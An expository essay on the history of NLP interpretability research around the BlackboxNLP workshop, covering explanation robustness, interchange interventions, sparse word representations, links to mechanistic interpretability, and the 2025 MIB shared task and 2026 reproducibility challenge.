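One measure of the difference between two explanations is how far the centre of the scores moves. With *t* as a word's position and *s* as its score, the centre is

Σ (*t* × *s*) / Σ *s*

In this phrase, "tedious" is at position 3 and "film" is at position 4. If "tedious" had the entire score, the centre would be 3. Moving half of the score to "film" would shift the centre to 3.5.

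| Sentence | Confidence in "negative" | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| a sometimes tedious film | 0.98 | 0 |
| a sometimes exasperating film | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| a sometimes exasperating flick | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| a occasionally exasperating flick | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The first swap is the most informative because it accounted for most of the shift in the explanation but hardly affected the model's confidence. By the third swap, the sentence is ungrammatical and the model is close to undecided, so a change in the explanation is less surprising.

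The centre is an imperfect measure because scores can be negative. With 0.5 on "tedious" and −0.4 on "film", the centre would be (1.5 − 1.6) / 0.1 = −1, a position before the start of the text. Sinha and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, which usually led to larger changes in the ranking of the words.

They used that distance to choose the swaps, changed fewer than 10% of the words in film reviews, and compared the two rankings. For DistilBERT, the average correlation was 0.65 with integrated gradients and 0.64 with LIME, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they picked at random among the acceptable replacements, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.79, so more than half of the drop came from swapping words at all rather than from choosing swaps to disturb the explanation.

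The replacements were not always good synonyms either. "A charming and often affecting journey" became "a beautifull and often afflicted rook", which the model still classified as positive. The altered film reviews also had more than twice the perplexity of the originals, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

RoBERTa is a stronger case, because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four swaps while its explanations kept changing. But a model can reach the same answer through a different computation, in which case a faithful explanation should change. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either the original explanation or the changed one is wrong. It does show a practical risk, which is that someone who controls the wording of a text can change which words an explanation highlights without changing the model's decision.

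Sinha and colleagues also tested a version of BERT with extra training to keep its answers steady under word swaps. Its explanations were no steadier, with a correlation of 0.53 for integrated gradients in the same test. The researchers did not report figures for BERT without that training, so the effect of the training is unknown.

### Do people's explanations match the model?

In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) asked whether people can tell why a model made a mistake. They used ANLI, a dataset of the same kind as MNLI. ANLI's creators wrote sentences to fool a model. When a sentence fooled it, the writer explained why the correct answer was right and why they thought the model had gone wrong.

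Prasad and colleagues turned each explanation into scores for the words of the original text. The simplest method gave a word 1 if it also appeared in the explanation and 0 if it did not, ignoring common words such as "the". The second method used a model trained with the explanations as extra input. For the third, three of the researchers marked the words in 60 examples that they believed the explanation's writer had considered important.

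They then measured how closely these scores correlated with the model's own scores, which they calculated using integrated gradients. They subtracted the correlation for an explanation of a different example, because some words might get high scores in any text. A result of 0 means the right explanation matched the model no better than a random one. The table gives results for the 60 examples and each model's accuracy on ANLI as a whole.

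| Model | Accuracy on ANLI | Match by shared words | Match by authors' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 48.0% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BERT, large | 49.2% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa, base | 50.5% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa, large | 55.4% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA, base | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA, large | 58.1% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | 40.0% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

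People's explanations matched the models to some degree, but never closely. In all three pairs of Transformers, the larger version was more accurate but matched less well. Size alone does not explain the differences in match, since the LSTM and the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, both matched less well than the base version of BERT. Accuracy does not explain them either, because its correlation with the authors' marks was close to zero (−0.04) when the bag-of-words model was left out. The match also did not predict which models would avoid the shortcuts tested by HANS.

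These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether people understand a model's correct answers. Each explanation was also about the model its writer had tried to fool, which was not necessarily the one being tested. The ways of scoring explanations agreed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.24 between scores based on shared words and the authors' marks.

The most serious difficulty is that the model's side of the comparison may be wrong. Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients over attention because of Jain and Wallace's criticism of attention, though they also cited Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. They treated the scores as a faithful account of the model, but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on a best method. Integrated gradients was among the methods that failed on Hao's hand-built networks, and was one of the two that Sinha and colleagues found easy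 to disturb. A poor match could therefore mean that people misunderstand the model, or that the scores misrepresent it. If integrated gradients is less accurate for larger networks, the larger models would match less well even if people understood them as well as the small ones.

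## From the workshop to mechanistic interpretability and AI safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal components and steps by which a network produces a behaviour. Many researchers in the field are worried about AI safety, and their work now overlaps heavily with what BlackboxNLP publishes. Two papers from Pinter's years as an organizer resemble methods that later became popular in mechanistic interpretability. Documented links connect one of them to work published in 2025, but the evidence connecting the other to later work is much weaker.

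### Swapping representations between sentences

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether BERT had learned that negation reverses implications. For example, "dancing" implies "moving", so "not moving" implies "not dancing".

They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun, 1,202 of them with "not". For example, "The three children are not holding flowers" follows from "The three children are not holding plants", but not the other way round. A version of BERT trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for this kind of task, was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it was evidently ignoring the word. SNLI contains only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, which gave BERT little chance to learn the rule. After further training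 on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90.0% on negated pairs with different nouns.

A short procedure solves every pair:

1. Work out whether the second noun is more general or more specific than the first.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that result.
3. Answer "follows" if the result is now "more general", and "does not follow" otherwise.

A model might reach 90% without using this procedure. If BERT does use it, one of its representations must hold the result of step 1. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 representations, those of the two nouns and of a marker at the start of the input in each of BERT's 12 layers. Probes could recover the result of step 1 from 34 of the 36, so probing barely narrows down which of them BERT relies on.

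They therefore turned to what they called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on two examples, copies one representation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. Suppose the first example is the one about plants and flowers, and the second is "A pug is running" followed by "A dog is running". "Flowers" is more specific than "plants", while "dog" is more general than "pug". If the copied representation holds this relation, BERT should now treat "flowers" as the more general word. The "not" then reverses the relation, and the answer should change from "follows" to "does not follow", although the text is the same as before. A representation copied from an example with the same relation should change nothing. For any examples *i* and *j* and a location *L*, the prediction is:

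BERT(*i*, with *L* copied from *j*) = procedure(*i*, with the result of step 1 copied from *j*)

Geiger and colleagues tried this on every pairing of examples, about 7 million (2,678²), using the second noun's representation in the third layer, the location that had looked most promising in a smaller trial. They then searched for groups of examples within which the swaps had the predicted effect, and found four, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

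BERT's agreement with the procedure is clearly not accidental, but it is limited. The four groups contain at most 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset. The largest group covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so BERT may have learned something about those nouns rather than a general rule. Geiger and colleagues pointed out that their search could have missed larger groups. BERT might also store the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a representation.

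The paper builds on earlier work from the same circle. It cites the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues at the 2018 workshop, and it follows a study by Dieuwke Hupkes and others in probing a network for the variables of a step-by-step procedure. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, cite the paper as a source of the interchange intervention, together with a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and others. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the same two papers with the first use of activation patching on neural networks. Activation patching is the more common name for this kind of technique.

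This is good evidence that a BlackboxNLP paper contributed to mechanistic interpretability, but weaker evidence that the workshop itself made a difference. Vig and colleagues published at a different conference, though Belinkov was a co-author, and Geiger and colleagues had put their paper online in April 2020, seven months before the workshop.

### Writing a word as a sum of other words

Language systems often represent a word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, rewrote such vectors as weighted sums of a few others, chosen from a menu of 3,000 ordinary words and 11 grammatical properties such as "plural". Leaving out the grammatical terms and some smaller ones, the result for one word was:

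tornado = 0.72 × hurricane + 0.28 × typhoon + 0.23 × tractor + 0.05 × earthquake + …

For the ordinary words, the method looks for the list of weights *s* that minimizes

‖*v* − *sB*‖² + *α* Σ|*s*|

where *v* is the original vector (after removal of its grammatical part) and *B* contains the vectors on the menu. The first term keeps the sum close to the original. The second adds a cost for every weight, which pushes most of them to zero. In the version that Templeton mainly used, a word had about 20 non-zero entries on average.

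Templeton tested whether people could make sense of the new dimensions by showing them five words, four of which scored highly on the same dimension, and asking which did not belong. They were right 31% of the time with the original vectors, 80% with the new ones, and 84% when they also saw the dimension's label, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple classifier of film reviews did slightly better with the new vectors (86.5% against 85.4%), but accuracy on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" fell from 88% to 20%. The labels could also be misleading. For example, the dimension labelled "shall" contained "henceforth", "herein" and "hereby", and seems to represent a formal tone.

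Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to make a similar trade-off inside large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Unlike Templeton's vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, activations depend on the context, and researchers can change them while the model runs. Sparse autoencoders also lack ready-made labels, which Templeton considered the paper's main contribution. They learn their own features, one for each number in the list, and someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

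The part they share is older. Templeton cites Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, who made word vectors sparse in 2015, and Anant Subramanian and colleagues, who did so with a sparse autoencoder in 2018. Also in 2018, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues presented a related idea at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*.

The second author of the 2023 Anthropic paper that set off much of the work on sparse autoencoders is also called Adly Templeton, and is very probably the same person. That would link the two papers through one researcher's career, but would not show that the earlier one shaped the later one. Templeton had posted a version of the earlier paper online in April 2020, so, like Geiger's paper, it could be read before the workshop.

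### A separate start in computer vision

The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from research on images. Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The articles were about "circuits", small parts of a network that account for one behaviour. Interpretability in computer vision then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a decision, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuits from them. Researchers from the project later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Doubts about saliency were thus growing in computer vision around the time Hao presented similar doubts at BlackboxNLP.

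The people who took up this work on language models mostly came from outside NLP. Many came to it through the argument that such models could threaten human survival and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

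Those who did find out were often annoyed. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. In one, from 2023, Belinkov objected that a paper left out roughly five years of earlier work. A popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, two years after work by Geiger and Vig. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that, for language models, the new field's goals and methods directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

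If the complaints are right, however, they count against the idea that BlackboxNLP contributed to the new field, because people who reinvented probing had not learned it from the workshop. The continuity that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe is largely in subject matter, and two groups can reach the same method independently. They also write from the workshop's side of the divide, since Wiegreffe had edited its 2022 proceedings. Pinter is among the people they thank for discussion and feedback.

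Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. The strictest technical sense is finding causal mechanisms inside a network. By that definition, Geiger and colleagues were already doing it in 2020, while Templeton, who did not intervene on a model, was not. A looser technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for whatever the newer community produces, which would exclude both papers, and others use it for all interpretability research.

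The two groups have since moved closer. In 2023, BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability and published a paper by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer field. The workshop's 2021 call for papers did not mention mechanistic interpretability, but its 2026 *Call for Papers* lists it as a topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute part of the shift to students' interest and to millions of dollars in grants from charities concerned about AI risk. Mechanistic interpretability has therefore also influenced the workshop.

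### Growth within NLP

Interpretability was growing in NLP well beyond BlackboxNLP. For its main conference in July 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (2020) introduced four new tracks, one of them on interpreting and analysing models. The conference's program chairs said that understanding the best models had become critical as researchers pushed for higher performance. Workshop organizers Alishahi, Chrupała and Belinkov were three of the new track's eight area chairs. The field as a whole was also expanding, and submissions to the conference had more than doubled in two years.

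Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure how much this research affected the rest of NLP. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023. The number of interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. Most citations of these papers came from papers on other subjects. But citations can be just background, and 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper.

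Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, including Pinter. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but few thought that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, so the survey probably makes interpretability look somewhat more important than a random sample would.

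These figures describe a field in which BlackboxNLP was one venue among several. Mosbach and colleagues excluded the workshop's papers from their starting set, so the figures do not show how much of the influence came from the workshop.

### A common test in 2025

Some of the workshop's participants link it to mechanistic interpretability more clearly than citation counts do. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods. At least four of its 23 authors (Geiger, Michael Hanna, Wiegreffe and Belinkov) had taken part in the 2020 or 2021 workshop as authors, reviewers or organizers. BlackboxNLP made the benchmark its 2025 shared task, and four teams entered ten methods in two tracks. Participation was narrower than it sounds, because two teams shared eight of their nine members and a third included Arad and Belinkov, who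 helped run the task.

The first track was about finding circuits. One of its problems uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A method has to pick out the connections inside the model that produce this answer. The test then gives everything outside the proposed circuit the values it would have had for a different sentence with a different answer. If the circuit is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". The score is called faithfulness:

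*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)]

Here *m* is the gap between the logits of the two answers, and "empty" means that the test has replaced every component. If the gap in favour of "Mary" is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

A large circuit is easier to make faithful than a small one, so each submission included circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The organizers combined the results into two scores. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

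The choice matters because a circuit can outperform the model it comes from by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer. On the sentences about Mary and John, a method that combined several existing techniques had the best first score for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, narrowly beating the best existing method by 2.43 to 2.30. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so these circuits performed the task well but were poor descriptions of GPT-2. On the second score, where 0 is perfect, all three teams reached 0.02, and existing methods had already reached 0.03. The team with Arad and Belinkov did especially well on this score by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. But its method scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with the larger model Llama 3.1, where an existing method scored 0.09. No method was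 best overall, and none of the entries covered every combination of model and task.

The second track comes directly from the 2020 experiment. A method has to find where a model stores one variable, such as a city's continent, and test that location with an interchange intervention. If the researcher copies only the continent from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still in France. The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the expected effect in Llama 3.1, averaged over its layers.

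| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole representation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected single numbers (neurons) | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| New entry, simpler version | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| New entry, more flexible version | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Geiger and colleagues swapped whole representations in 2020 and suspected that this was too crude. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others published in 2024, learns which directions within a representation hold the variable. Both new entries extend this method. Sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons, and Mueller and colleagues report the same for the benchmark more generally.

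The comparison somewhat favours Geiger's line of work, because distributed alignment search learns from examples of the variable it has to find and trains on interventions like those in the test. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about which variables researchers will look for. The result shows which method best finds a known variable, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for may still prefer a sparse autoencoder.

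Arad and colleagues also warn that the more flexible entry might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Zhang and Bowman had found the same problem with probes in 2018. The simpler version did just as well on these tests, so the extra flexibility carried this risk for little benefit.

The benchmark has limited bearing on AI safety. Its tasks cover cities, sentences like the one about Mary and John, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions and school science. None tests whether a method can detect deception or another dangerous tendency, and the largest of the four models has only 8 billion parameters. Arad and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, a charity that funds mechanistic interpretability, among their supporters. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk disagree about how much mechanistic interpretability will help.

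### The 2026 reproducibility challenge

For 2026, BlackboxNLP asked researchers to check published interpretability results instead of competing on a benchmark. They could try stronger baselines, remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, repeat the work on other models or languages, or evaluate it differently. The organizers welcomed negative results, which are hard to publish elsewhere. Entries were due at the end of July, before the workshop in Budapest on 28 October.

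One reason for the challenge was recent evidence that probes, feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random values. The 2018 workshop had raised this concern only about probing. The challenge's short reading list includes both LessWrong posts and a BlackboxNLP paper, so researchers from both communities now have the same results to check.
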